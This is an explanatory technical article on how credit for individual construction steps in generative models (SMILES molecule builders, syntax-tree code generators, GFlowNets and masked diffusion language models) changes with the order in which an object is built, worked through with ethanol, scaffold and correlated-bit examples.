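# Does credit for a construction step depend on the order in which an object was built?

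## How one molecule or program can be built in many orders

Generative models are computer programs that learn from examples to produce new objects, such as molecules, sentences or code. Many build each object one part at a time. People who study the results often want to know how much each step contributed to a property of the finished object, such as a proposed drug's solubility or whether a function passes its tests. But most objects can be built in more than one order, and the usual ways of assigning credit can give the same step a large share in one order and a small share in another.

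A *construction step* is one action that extends a partial object, such as adding an atom, attaching a ready-made fragment, expanding a node in a program's syntax tree, or filling in a word or symbol. A *state* is the partial object that exists after some of the steps. A *valid order* is a sequence of steps that the construction rules allow and that ends in the given object.

### Ethanol, atom by atom

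Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, has two carbon atoms and an oxygen atom in a row, with the oxygen at one end. Chemists call these its heavy atoms and usually leave out the hydrogens, which can be inferred from them. Suppose a builder may start with any heavy atom but must bond each later one to an atom already in place. Two of the six possible orderings break this rule because they start with the two end atoms, which aren't bonded to each other. The other four are valid, and each matches one string in SMILES (Simplified Molecular Input Line Entry System), a widely used way to write a molecule as a line of text.

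| Order of the atoms | SMILES string | State after one step | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| end carbon, middle carbon, oxygen | CCO | methane | ethane | ethanol |
| oxygen, middle carbon, end carbon | OCC | water | methanol | ethanol |
| middle carbon, end carbon, oxygen | C(C)O | methane | ethane | ethanol |
| middle carbon, oxygen, end carbon | C(O)C | methane | methanol | ethanol |

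SMILES treats a molecule as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as links. To write the string, software first cuts one bond in every ring, which leaves a tree. It then picks a starting atom and walks the tree depth-first, following one branch to its end before returning for the next, and writes down each atom as it reaches it. Parentheses enclose side branches, and a pair of matching digits marks the two ends of a cut ring bond, so cyclohexane, a ring of six carbons, is written C1CCCCC1. *Investigating Graph Neural Networks and Classical Feature-Extraction Techniques* (2024) explains that the string depends on which bonds are cut, where the walk starts, and the order in which branches are listed. Ethanol has no ring, so only the last two choices apply. Starting at either end gives CCO or OCC, and starting in the middle gives C(C)O or C(O)C. The manual *SMILES*, from the software company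 Daylight, lists OCC and C(O)C as valid inputs for ethanol. Both are converted to CCO, the string selected by a fixed convention. Such a convention gives each object a *canonical order*.

The states and steps form a directed graph, in which each arrow is a step. For ethanol the graph has three paths:

```
nothing → methane → ethane   → ethanol
nothing → methane → methanol → ethanol
nothing → water   → methanol → ethanol
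```

The paths share states. Two arrows lead into methanol, one from methane and one from water, and two lead into ethanol. Because several sequences of actions can end in the same molecule, the states form a directed acyclic graph, which is a network of one-way arrows without loops. They would form a tree if every sequence ended in a different object. Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021) made the graph structure central to their method in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*.

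The table has four rows but the graph has three paths, because CCO and C(C)O pass through the same states. A builder who has reached ethane can put the oxygen on either carbon, and both actions give the same molecule. Kim, Lee and Oh (2025), in *Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets*, call these equivalent actions and define a state as a class of structurally identical graphs. Other graph generators include the numbering of the atoms in the state, so they treat the two rows as separate paths. This choice affects any count of orders or average over them, and symmetry is common in practice. Kim and colleagues report that over half of the molecules in ZINC250k, a standard dataset, have more than one symmetry, and that 18 percent have four or more. Where the builder attaches an atom still matters when the positions are not equivalent. Adding a carbon to the carbon in methanol gives ethanol, while adding it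 to the oxygen gives dimethyl ether.

### A short function

Programs offer the same freedom, with a complication about what counts as the object. This function makes two assignments that do not depend on each other and then returns a product:

```
def f(x, y):
    a = x + 1
    b = y * 2
    return a * b
```

One way to write it is from left to right, one token (a name, number or symbol) at a time. The three lines of the body contain fourteen tokens, and this rule allows only one order for them. Early code generators worked this way and, according to *Generative Code Modeling with Graphs* (2018), sometimes produced text that broke the language's grammar.

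Later systems instead built the program's syntax tree, the tree of its grammatical parts, by expanding one node at a time with a grammar rule. For example, a system could build the body of the function in seven steps: open three slots for statements, choose the type of statement for each slot, and write the expression for each statement. The type must come before the expression in each slot, but the slots are otherwise independent, so the last six steps can interleave in $6!/(2!\,2!\,2!) = 90$ ways. Practical systems allow fewer orders. *A Syntactic Neural Model for General-Purpose Code Generation* (2017) expands the tree depth-first and from left to right, which leaves only one. If a model must finish each statement before starting the next but can choose which statement to take up, six orders remain. *Exploring Dynamic Selection of Branch Expansion Orders for Code Generation* (2021) reports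 that branch order has an important effect on a model's performance. Construction can also start below the top of the tree. *Learning to Synthesize* (2018) adds rules that grow a tree upwards, so a builder could begin with the product `a * b` and then put the return statement around it. With rules in both directions, several sequences can in general produce the same tree.

A model can also fill in the body by position. It starts with fourteen blanks and may complete the return line before either assignment. If it fills one blank at a time, in any order, there are 14! possible orders, about 87 billion.

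Swapping the two assignment lines, by contrast, changes the function's text and syntax tree but not the results it returns. The two versions are different objects to someone explaining the text, but one object with its lines in two orders to someone explaining the computation. Anyone who claims that credit depends on the order must therefore first specify whether the text or the computation is the object that stays the same.

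### Precedence constraints and linear extensions

A *precedence constraint* is a rule that one step must come before another. If no line of the function may use a name before that name has a value, both assignments must come before the return statement, but either assignment can come first. A *linear extension* is a complete ordering of the steps that respects every precedence constraint. Two of the six orderings of the three lines are linear extensions. The ninety ways to expand the syntax tree are also linear extensions, under the constraint that each part of the tree must exist before the model expands it.

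Ethanol fits the definition less neatly. If the builder starts at the middle carbon, that carbon must come before both the end carbon and the oxygen, which gives two linear extensions. Starting at the end carbon gives one linear extension, and so does starting at the oxygen. No single set of precedence constraints produces exactly these four orders. Each pair of atoms appears in both orders among the four, so no constraint holds for all of them, and without constraints all six orderings would be allowed. Rings cause the same difficulty even after the starting atom is fixed. An atom in a ring can join the growing molecule through either of its neighbours, so the rule requires at least one neighbour to come first but doesn't specify which. Methods that average over linear extensions therefore suit syntax trees directly, but suit molecules only after someone has chosen a starting atom and decided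 how to handle rings.

SMILES also writes atoms in the order of a depth-first walk, which has to finish one arm of a molecule before it begins another. Ethanol is too small to show this restriction. In chloromethyl ethyl ether, CCOCCl, an oxygen joins two arms of two heavy atoms each. A builder who starts at the oxygen and extends either arm at each step can add the other four atoms in six orders, but a depth-first walk can follow only two of them.

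### Order, kind of step and notation

People often use "order" for three kinds of change that affect step credit differently. The simplest is reordering, where the same steps happen in a different sequence, as in the rows of the ethanol table. Every row includes the step that adds the oxygen, so it makes sense to compare that step's credit across rows.

A change in the kind of step is harder to deal with. Acetanilide has ten heavy atoms, which can be grouped into three fragments: a ring of six carbons, a nitrogen, and an acetyl group containing the only oxygen. A generator that adds one atom at a time needs ten steps to build it, while one that adds whole fragments needs three, and no reordering turns the three steps into the ten. The fragment generator never adds the oxygen alone, so it has no credit to compare with the atom generator's credit for that step.

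The number of steps can also change in less obvious ways. The model in *Learning-Order Autoregressive Models with Application to Molecular Graph Generation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) fills in a full grid of atoms and possible bonds, including entries that record the absence of a bond. Ethanol then takes six steps: three atoms, two bonds, and one entry to record that the end carbon and the oxygen do not bond. If these steps can come in any order, there are 720 orders, compared with four when each new atom must bond to one already placed. For code, *A Syntactic Neural Model for General-Purpose Code Generation* describes a shortcut that merges a chain of grammar rules, so that one action replaces three.

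The same molecule can be written in different ways even when its atoms are visited in the same order. In Daylight's manual, `C-C-O` and `[CH3][CH2][OH]` are also valid for ethanol, and both follow the same route as `CCO`, from the end carbon to the oxygen. A model that writes one character at a time needs extra actions for the hyphens and brackets. A notation can also allow more orders. In SMILES, a dot omits the usual bond between one atom and the next, but matching digits can still bond atoms across it, so `C1.O2.C12` is a valid way to write ethanol. This string puts the middle carbon last, which the rule of connected growth forbids.

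SAFE (Sequential Attachment-based Fragment Embedding) applies this trick systematically. It writes a molecule as fragments separated by dots and uses shared digits to mark the bonds that join them. Acetanilide becomes c13ccccc1.CC2=O.N23, and the three blocks can appear in any of six orders. Kaushal, Teige and Penmatsa (2026), in *What to randomize matters*, used SAFE to vary the order of the fragments separately from the order of the atoms within them. They trained small language models on strings for the same 1,000 molecules and matched the number of strings for each molecule, since a molecule with three fragments allows at most 6 fragment orders and one with six allows up to 720. Out of 10,000 samples, the models produced 712 novel molecules by the study's main count when only the atom order varied, 1,026 when only the fragment order varied, and 6,977 when both did. In a second matched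 comparison, with the same molecules, number of strings and training steps, randomized SAFE produced 7,067 and randomized SMILES 2,562, so the notation made a large difference. These figures measure what a model learns to generate, and credit for single steps need not change by similar amounts.

In *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?*, Kenneth, Adams and colleagues (2026) examined a model trained only on canonical SMILES. Valid strings in an unfamiliar order disturbed the model's internal representations more than invalid strings did, largely through features that track position in the string.

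### Three families of generator

An *autoregressive* model produces a sequence one element at a time and conditions each element on those before it. In symbols, the probability of a sequence $x$ of length $L$ is

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}).$$

For a SMILES model, the elements are the characters or tokens of the string, and the state is the part written so far. These states form a tree because each partial string can be reached in only one way. CCO and OCC are separate strings in this tree, although they represent the same molecule. Some states are not molecules, such as C(O, which occurs partway through writing C(O)C and has an unclosed parenthesis. Graph models add atoms and bonds directly, so they need an ordering of the nodes. According to *FLAGG* (2026), there is usually no canonical ordering, and a model may have to train on many permutations, possibly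 all $n!$ for $n$ nodes. In *Let There Be Order*, Bu, Mehrab and Karpatne (2023) criticise earlier work for using breadth-first or depth-first traversal without fully justifying the choice. An any-order model trains on orders drawn uniformly from all permutations, whereas Wang and colleagues learn the order from data.

A *generative flow network*, or GFlowNet, builds objects in steps so that the probability of each finished object $x$ is proportional to a reward $R(x)$, such as its predicted strength of binding to a protein. Bengio and colleagues designed it for searches that need a varied batch of good candidates. They proved that if a method with the same aim treats the graph of states as a tree, it generates each object with probability proportional to $n(x)R(x)$, where $n(x)$ is the number of sequences that can build $x$. Methanol can be built in two orders and ethanol in four, so with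 equal rewards ethanol would appear twice as often, and for larger molecules the distortion can grow exponentially. A GFlowNet avoids this by treating reward as a fluid that runs along the graph's arrows, with as much entering each intermediate state as leaves it, and choosing each action in proportion to the flow through its arrow. *Hit Expansion via Localized Exploration of Synthesizable Chemical Space* (2026) lists applications to molecules, biological sequences, chemical synthesis routes and crystals.

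Many GFlowNets also have a *backward policy*, which *gfnx* (2025) defines as a probability distribution over the parents of a state, in other words over the ways to undo the last step. Madan, Rector-Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Learning GFlowNets From Partial Episodes For Improved Convergence And Stability*, give a condition that links it to the forward policy, the rule for choosing the next step. For every complete path $\tau$ that ends in $x$,

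$$Z\,P_F(\tau) = R(x)\,P_B(\tau \mid x),$$

where $P_F$ and $P_B$ are the forward and backward probabilities of the path and $Z$ is the sum of all rewards. A model that satisfies the condition produces $x$ with probability $R(x)/Z$. Dividing by that probability shows that, among the runs that end in $x$, each path occurs with frequency $P_B(\tau \mid x)$. The backward policy is therefore a distribution over the orders that lead to an object. Suppose it gives equal probability to every parent. Undoing ethanol then leads to ethane half the time and to methanol half the time, and methanol in turn splits evenly between methane and water. The path through ethane has probability 1/2 and the other two have 1/4 each.

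A *masked diffusion language model* starts from a sequence of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in no fixed order. During training, the network learns to predict randomly blanked-out tokens in real text from the visible ones. *DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) splits each generation step into two operations. A policy selects which positions to fill next, and the network predicts the tokens there. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that in the standard procedure, a token stays fixed once it is in place. The order in which the positions are filled is the *reveal order*. There are $L!$ reveal orders for $L$ positions if each step fills one position, and more if a step can fill several. For example, the three characters of CCO have 6 reveal orders when filled one at a time and 13 when a step can fill several.

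Leading models usually choose positions by a fixed rule rather than at random. They may first fill the positions where the network is most confident, or they may go left to right. Under a confidence rule, the reveal order depends on the tokens themselves, so two texts of the same length can be filled in different orders. Turok and colleagues also note that one trained network yields a different distribution over texts for each policy for choosing positions, and *Scheduling Thoughts* (2026) concludes that the choice of schedule matters in practice. Researchers already apply the method to programs, as in *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models* (2026). *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026) introduced an open text diffusion model from Google with 26 billion parameters that generates whole blocks of text at once.

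### What step credit is supposed to explain

A solubility test gives ethanol the same result whichever of the four orders produced it. *Step credit* is a number for how much one step contributed to such a result. The step that adds the oxygen comes first in OCC, where it acts on nothing, and last in CCO, where it acts on ethane. A method that measures what each step changes when it happens therefore need not give this step the same credit in both orders.

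Whether it is a fault for a step's credit to change with the construction order depends on what the credit is meant to explain. An *object-level explanation* accounts for why the finished object has a property, whoever or whatever built it. A *process-level explanation* accounts for how a particular model produced the object in a particular run. The order is part of the run and leaves no trace in the molecule. Does credit that changes with the order still explain anything about the object, or only the run? And what would it take to get credit that stays the same?

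## Why the credit of a step changes with the order

Most measures of step credit compare the partial object before a step with the partial object after it, so the result usually varies with the order. Giving every step an equal share would avoid this. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which is widely used to train language models to reason, gives equal credit to all the tokens in a sampled solution. But Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* that a mistake in the last step then penalizes all the good steps before it. Separating good steps from bad ones requires some value for the intermediate states.

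### Marginal contributions

Suppose that every state $s$ has a value $v(s)$, such as a predicted solubility. A construction passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_T$, from the empty state to the finished object. The *marginal contribution* of step $t$ is the value just after the step minus the value just before it:

$$c_t = v(s_t) - v(s_{t-1}).$$

In the sum over all steps, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain:

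$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t = v(s_T) - v(s_0).$$

Every valid order starts from the same empty state and ends in the same object. The total credit is therefore the same for every order, and the order affects only how much of it each step gets.

Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, encountered the same problem outside generative modelling. To explain changes such as a shift in a retailer's stock levels, they considered replacing the old causes with the new ones one at a time and recording how much each replacement changed the result. The contributions always sum to the total change, but each depends on which causes were replaced before it, which leaves the procedure "in danger of becoming arbitrary". To address this, they averaged each cause's contribution over all orders.

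A small example shows how much the division of credit can change with the order. A builder must start with a scaffold A, the core of a molecule, and can then attach two substituents, B and C, in either order. The values are $v(\text{empty}) = 0$, $v(A) = 1$, $v(AB) = v(AC) = 2$ and $v(ABC) = 6$.

| Order | Credit of A | Credit of B | Credit of C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
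| A, C, B | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |

Either substituent alone adds 1 to the scaffold's value, but the two together add 5. They might be two groups that hold a protein firmly only when both are present. The extra 3 comes from having both, but the marginal contribution credits all of it to whichever substituent is added second. Someone who saw only the first row would conclude that C matters four times as much as B, although swapping B and C would not change any of the values.

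### Interactions and adjacent swaps

The *interaction* of two steps is the amount by which their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects at the same state. If $S$ is a state at which either $b$ or $c$ could come next, and $S+b$ is the state after adding $b$, the interaction is

$$I(b,c \mid S) = v(S+b+c) - v(S+b) - v(S+c) + v(S).$$

For the two substituents, this is $6 - 2 - 2 + 1 = 3$, which is also the difference between B's two credits.

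The match holds for any set of steps with precedence constraints, provided that the value of a state depends only on which steps the builder has taken, not their order. Take two linear extensions that differ only in the order of two adjacent steps, $b$ and $c$, and let $S$ be the state before both. The credit of $b$ is $v(S+b) - v(S)$ when it goes first and $v(S+b+c) - v(S+c)$ when it goes second. Subtracting the first from the second gives $I(b,c \mid S)$. The same move changes the credit of $c$ by $-I(b,c \mid S)$. Every other step starts and ends at the same states in both orders, so its credit stays the same.

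Adjacent swaps can turn any linear extension into any other. Grinberg and Roby (2022), in *Birational rowmotion on a rectangle over a noncommutative ring*, call this a folklore result. To prove it, let $L$ and $M$ be two linear extensions, and let $x$ be the first step of $M$. No constraint fixes the order of $x$ and any step that precedes it in $L$, because $x$ comes before that step in $M$ and after it in $L$. So $x$ can move to the front of $L$ by adjacent swaps, and every order along the way is valid. The second step of $M$ can then move to second place in the same way, and so on until $L$ has turned into $M$.

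Each step therefore has the same credit in all linear extensions if every interaction that can arise in such a swap is zero. The converse also holds. If $I(b,c \mid S)$ is not zero at some state $S$ that the builder can reach, the builder can go to $S$, take $b$ and $c$ in either order, and finish in the same way, and the two orders give $b$ different credit.

This condition is demanding because it requires each step to have a fixed worth, so that the value of any state is the value of the empty state plus the worths of the steps taken so far. Checking a few orders is not enough to establish it. When a step moves past several others, its credit changes by the sum of its interactions with them, and positive and negative interactions can cancel. A step can therefore have the same credit at the beginning and end of a construction but a different credit in the middle.

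Credit can also be independent of the order when the parts depend on each other completely. In the short function from the previous section, two assignments must come before the return statement. Suppose the function scores 1 if it passes its tests and 0 otherwise, and that it always fails while a line is missing. The return statement comes last in both linear extensions, so it gets all the credit in both. The assignments get none, although the function cannot work without them. The constraint only allows the two assignments to swap, and their interaction is zero because the function fails without the return statement whether it has one assignment or both. If a masked diffusion language model filled in the three lines in any order, whichever line came last would get the 1. The precedence constraint prevents this variation by excluding the orders in which an assignment comes last.

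Molecules do not fit precedence constraints neatly, as ethanol showed, but the swap argument still works if the builder bonds each new atom to one already in place. An atom that can bond to a small partial molecule can still join after the molecule has grown, so it can move earlier in the order one swap at a time. The first two atoms always bond to each other, so they can also swap, which changes the starting atom. Valid swaps therefore link all four orders for ethanol, and the same is true for molecules with rings.

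Even for a property as simple as mass, the credit of a step can depend on the order. If hydrogens fill the free bonds of each partial molecule, the approximate molecular masses of the states of ethanol are 18 for water, 16 for methane, 30 for ethane, 32 for methanol and 46 for ethanol. With the empty state at 0, the oxygen gets 18 when it comes first and 16 in each of the other three orders, because two atoms each lose a hydrogen when they bond and the first atom arrives without forming a bond. The interaction of the oxygen and the middle carbon at the empty state is $32 - 18 - 16 + 0 = -2$. If the empty state had a value of 2, the oxygen would get 16 in every order and each carbon 14. The value of the empty state therefore determines whether the credit depends on the order, and no measurement can settle that value.

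### Log-probability of a step

A model that fills in an object part by part gives each part a probability, and many methods use the logarithm of that probability as the step's credit. If the model fills positions in the order $\sigma(1), \ldots, \sigma(L)$, the credit of step $t$ is

$$c_t = \log_2 p\left(x_{\sigma(t)} \mid x_{\sigma(1)}, \ldots, x_{\sigma(t-1)}\right).$$

With its sign reversed, the credit of a step is the number of bits needed to encode that step. A part that the model could predict with certainty needs no bits, and a surprising part needs many. By the chain rule of probability, the credits sum to $\log_2 p(x)$. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models*, describe the ideal case, in which the model has the exact conditional probabilities and fills one position at a time. Every order then gives the object the same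 total probability. However, *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports a trained model whose total changes with the order in which positions are revealed.

The order affects how the total is divided among the steps, even in the ideal case. For example, two perfectly correlated fair bits are both 0 half the time and both 1 half the time. If both turn out to be 1, whichever bit the model reveals first had a probability of 1/2, so it adds one bit to the total. The other then has a probability of 1 and adds nothing. Reversing the order keeps the total at one bit but moves all of it from one position to the other.

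This is the scaffold example again with a different value function. Let $v(S) = \log_2 p(x_S)$, where $p(x_S)$ is the probability that the positions in $S$ hold the symbols they do. The log-probability of a step is then its marginal contribution, and the interaction becomes

$$I(b,c \mid S) = \log_2 \frac{p(x_b, x_c \mid x_S)}{p(x_b \mid x_S)\,p(x_c \mid x_S)}.$$

Statisticians call this quantity the pointwise mutual information of the two symbols, given what is already in place. For the two bits it is $\log_2 \frac{1/2}{1/4} = 1$. It is zero when the symbols are independent given that state. Symbols in code are rarely independent, because a variable's name in one line makes the same name much more likely in another.

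*On the Generation Order in GFlowNets* (Gritsaev, Katasonov et al., 2026) studies a larger example of the same kind. Its checksum strings begin with random symbols, and a fixed rule then nearly determines each later symbol. In one version, a later symbol is the sum of two earlier ones modulo the alphabet size, $A$. If the rule has no exceptions, any two of the three symbols are independent, but together they determine the third. Each of the first two symbols to appear therefore takes $\log_2 A$ bits to specify, and whichever symbol comes last takes none. Two of these symbols have no interaction at the start but an interaction of $\log_2 A$ once the third is in place, so testing pairs of parts only at the empty state would miss it.

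The order also affects how well a model learns the probabilities. Gritsaev's team trained GFlowNets to produce checksum strings in fixed orders. When the random symbols all came first, all ten runs converged, after an average of 8,575 iterations. When the team swapped seven early positions with seven later ones, only one of ten runs converged within 100,000 iterations. *OrderGPT* (2026) explains that the chain rule permits any order, but each order requires different predictions. A trained network's log-probabilities therefore reflect both the dependence between the parts and the network's errors, which can be larger in some orders than in others.

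When the model also chooses which part to add next, the probability of each step includes that choice, and the credits sum to the log-probability of the whole path. Different paths to the same object can have different totals. In the earlier GFlowNet example, the path to ethanol through ethane was twice as likely as either of the other two. Its total is therefore one bit higher, although the molecule and its reward are the same.

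Some methods compare two models instead. *Se-DPO* (2026) builds on direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers. A token's credit there starts from

$$\hat r_t = \beta\left(\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model and $\beta$ sets the scale. *EP-GRPO* (2026) shows that the running sum of such terms acts as a value for the text so far. The value is a kind of average of the final reward over the ways in which the reference model might continue, with extra weight on high rewards. Each token's credit is the difference between two successive values, so it is again a marginal contribution.

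### Forward-looking GFlowNets and learned potentials

GFlowNet researchers often write the reward as $R(x) = e^{-\mathcal{E}(x)}$, where $\mathcal{E}(x)$ is the energy of the object, so low energy means high reward. An ordinary GFlowNet receives the energy only when the object is complete, which makes it hard to determine which steps were responsible for it.

Forward-looking GFlowNets give the model a signal at each step. Pan, Malkin and colleagues (2023), in *Better Training of GFlowNets with Local Credit and Incomplete Trajectories*, assume that the energy function also works on partial objects. The energy of a step is then

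$$\mathcal{E}(s \to s') = \mathcal{E}(s') - \mathcal{E}(s),$$

which is a marginal contribution with $v = -\mathcal{E}$ and the sign reversed. To use it in training, they start from a standard condition called detailed balance. For each step, the flow $F(s)$ through the earlier state times the forward probability of the step must equal the flow through the later state times the backward probability:

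$$F(s)\,P_F(s' \mid s) = F(s')\,P_B(s \mid s').$$

They then separate out the energy that the partial object already has, by defining $\tilde F(s) = e^{\mathcal{E}(s)}F(s)$. The condition becomes

$$\tilde F(s)\,P_F(s' \mid s) = \tilde F(s')\,P_B(s \mid s')\,e^{-\mathcal{E}(s \to s')}.$$

The network now has to learn only about the energy still to come, which explains the name. A model that meets the new condition still samples objects in proportion to their reward. Each step also provides its own training signal, so the network can learn from unfinished constructions.

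In one test, the model assembles a set in which each element adds a fixed amount of energy and the elements don't interact, so the energy of a step does not depend on the order. In another, the model joins building blocks into molecules that should bind to a protein, and a trained network predicts the binding energy of each partial molecule. Two blocks can easily interact in this prediction, and their credit then changes with the order. The method trained faster than earlier methods on both tasks, so order-dependent credit can still be a useful training signal.

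Jang, Kim and Ahn (2023), in *Learning Energy Decompositions for Partial Inference of GFlowNets*, objected that the energy of a partial object may be hard or impossible to compute, and may be a poor guide to the final result. In their example, a builder puts items of five kinds into a bag, and the energy is $-1$ if the bag holds seven identical items and 0 otherwise. The energy stays at 0 until the seventh identical item is added, so that item gets all the credit.

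Their method, LED-GFN (learning energy decompositions for GFlowNets), trains a second network to assign a number $\phi$, called a potential, to each transition between states. The potentials along a path should sum to the final energy:

$$\mathcal{E}(x) \approx \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \phi(s_t \to s_{t+1}).$$

Many sets of potentials have the right sum, and the training loss favours those that are evenly spread:

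$$\ell = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\left(\frac{\mathcal{E}(x)}{T} - \frac{1}{C}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} z_t\,\phi(s_t \to s_{t+1})\right)^2\right].$$

Each $z_t$ is a random switch that keeps a step (1) or drops it (0), and $C$ is the number of steps kept. The loss compares the average potential of the kept steps with the energy per step. If the potentials are unequal, this average varies with which steps are kept, which raises the loss. The expected loss over the switches equals the squared error of the average over all steps plus a multiple of the variance of the potentials along the path.

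For an object considered alone, the loss is therefore lowest when every step has the same potential. In the scaffold example, with potentials in units of the score, A, B and C would get 2 each in both orders. The two orders would then agree, but the potentials would give no information about the separate steps.

One step can lead to many different objects, so the same potential has to work for all of them. If the potentials along every path sum exactly to the energy of the finished object, any two paths to the same state must have the same running total, because both could continue with the same steps to the same object. Each potential is then the difference between the values of the states before and after the step. The swap result applies to these values even though they are learned by the network rather than measured.

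Suppose the builder can also make a molecule ABD, worth 0, by attaching B and D to the scaffold in either order. The step from A to AB can now lead to either a good molecule or a bad one. Assume the four orders are equally common, the sums are exact, and the potentials are otherwise as even as possible. The learned potentials are then 1 for A, 2 for AB and 3.5 for AC. The credits are 1, 1 and 4 in the order A, B, C, and 1, 2.5 and 2.5 in the order A, C, B. Credit again depends on the order, with an interaction of 1.5, although the score of ABC is still 6. Learned potentials can thus change because of other objects in the training data.

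LED-GFN did better than forward-looking GFlowNets at generating bags, molecules and RNA sequences, and about as well on two tasks where the energy of a partial object was already an ideal guide. The preference for even potentials also improved training. These experiments measured the quality and variety of the generated objects, so they support using the potentials as a training signal but don't show whether the potentials explain any particular object.

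### Partial objects without a value of their own

Calculating marginal contributions requires a value for every state, but many partial objects have no meaningful value. The unfinished string `C(O`, for example, has no solubility. *TSSR* (Levine, Luo and Kosaraju, 2026) trains a SMILES generator with a reward given only for complete strings. *Leveraging Partial SMILES Validation Scheme for Enhanced Drug Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) checks unfinished strings and gives a penalty of $-1$ at the first step that makes the string invalid. This check can locate a fatal error, but it doesn't assign a property value to the strings that pass. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025) looks for the atoms that influence a molecule generator's decisions, but analyses only the decision to stop, because the whole molecule is present at that point.

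Hydrogens can fill the free bonds of a partial molecular graph and turn it into a real molecule, but the property then belongs to that molecule, not to the partial graph. If a model builds ethanol and adds the oxygen last, the oxygen's credit for solubility comes from comparing ethanol with ethane, a comparison a chemist might well make. If it adds the oxygen first, the credit comes from comparing water with nothing. A property-prediction network will return a number for almost any partial graph, but it may have learned from finished molecules that look quite different.

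A common alternative is to value a state by what it is likely to become:

$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}[R(x) \mid s],$$

the average final reward over the ways in which a model would complete the object. Wang, Bi and Song (2026), in *Q-Steer*, train a network to predict this average for unfinished SMILES strings, and also for each possible next token. Singh's team estimates it by sampling. They cut each solution to a mathematics problem at five places, let the model continue several times from each cut, and use the fraction of correct answers as the value. The credit of a segment is the change in this fraction from its start to its end. With four continuations per cut, the continuations took up 91 percent of all the tokens generated in training. Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, use a cheaper method for a model that turns noise into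 a picture. They predict one finished picture from each noisy state, score it, and credit each step with the improvement in the score.

Expected rewards always exist if the model can finish the object, but they depend on the model. Suppose a builder always makes ABC, the molecule from the scaffold example. The expected score is 6 from the start, so every step gets zero credit in both orders. Now suppose a builder who has reached AB adds C half the time and otherwise stops with a score of 2. The expected score at AB is then 4, so adding C gets a credit of 2. It got 4 when AB was valued at its own score of 2. The molecule is the same in all three cases, but the credit changes with what the builder tends to do. This kind of credit therefore fits naturally in a process-level explanation, but it is doubtful whether it belongs in an object-level one.

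For a model that generates strings, the value of a partial molecule can also depend on how the builder reached it. The prefixes `OC` and `C(O)` both describe methanol, and adding a carbon to either can give ethanol, but the model may continue them differently. The swap result then no longer applies, because it assumes that the same parts have the same value however they were assembled. Exchanging the first two atoms can therefore change the credit of the third, even though the third atom joins the same partial molecule in the same place.

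## How far attributions move in practice

Interactions between an object's parts make the credit for a step depend on the order even if the model is perfect, because they are a property of the values that the credit is meant to explain. Trained models add another cause, *inconsistency*, which is an error that a better model would not make. An inconsistent model gives different answers to equivalent inputs, such as the strings `CCO` and `OCC`, or gives the same text different probabilities when they are calculated in two equivalent ways.

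Most measurements so far come from property predictors, which take a finished molecule and return a number. Evidence from generators is scarcer, and most of it concerns their performance rather than how credit moves between steps.

### Telling interaction from inconsistency

The total credit often separates the two causes. Take the two perfectly correlated bits from the previous section, both of which turned out to be 1, and suppose that a model has learned the link between them imperfectly. It gives a probability of 1/2 to whichever bit it reveals first. Once it can see the left bit, it gives 0.9 to the correct value on the right. Once it can see the right bit, it gives only 0.6 to the correct value on the left. The credits, in bits, are then:

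| Reveal order | Credit of left bit | Credit of right bit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, right | −1.00 | −0.15 | −1.15 |
| right, left | −0.74 | −1.00 | −1.74 |

With exact probabilities, both totals would be −1. In a *coherent* model, all conditional probabilities come from a single joint distribution, so the chain rule gives every order the same total, the logarithm of the object's joint probability.

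In a consistent model, interaction only moves credit from one bit to the other. Here the left bit gains 0.26 when it moves to second place, while the right bit loses 0.85 when it moves to first. The difference of about 0.6 bits is due to inconsistency. If the total for a fixed object changes with the order, the model must be inconsistent. A stable total is weaker evidence of consistency, because several inconsistencies can cancel.

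### A text generator with more than one total

*Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models* applies this check to a generator, the masked diffusion language model LLaDA-2.1-mini. The test used 1,000 passages from C4, a large collection of web text, each with 32 tokens of context followed by 128 tokens for the model to score. At each step, the experiment recorded the probability the model gave to the true token at one position and then revealed that token, so the text stayed the same when the order changed. LLaDA-2.1 works through a text in blocks of 32 tokens from left to right, so the order could vary only within a block.

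The experiment compared six orders. Three did not depend on the true text, namely left to right, right to left, and random. The other three used the true text to choose which token to reveal next. One chose the true token with the highest probability, another the one with the largest lead over its strongest competitor, and the third the one with the lowest probability. The average log-likelihood ranged from −3.00 nats per token for left to right to −3.49 for lowest probability first. (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) A difference of 0.49 nats makes each token about 1.6 times less likely on average. Over 128 tokens it adds up to 63 nats, a factor of about $10^{27}$ in the probability of the same passage.

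No one could generate text in the lowest-scoring order, because choosing that order requires knowing the text in advance. The test is still valid, since the chain rule holds for every order, however it was chosen. But a rule that always picks the least probable true token tends to select positions where the model's estimate is too low, so the gap between two ordinary orders is probably smaller than 0.49 nats.

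Another comparison in the study looks more like interaction. The left-to-right and highest-probability-first orders gave nearly the same total log-probability, but the variance of the log-probabilities across steps differed by a factor of about two. One order therefore had more of the total concentrated in a few difficult steps than the other.

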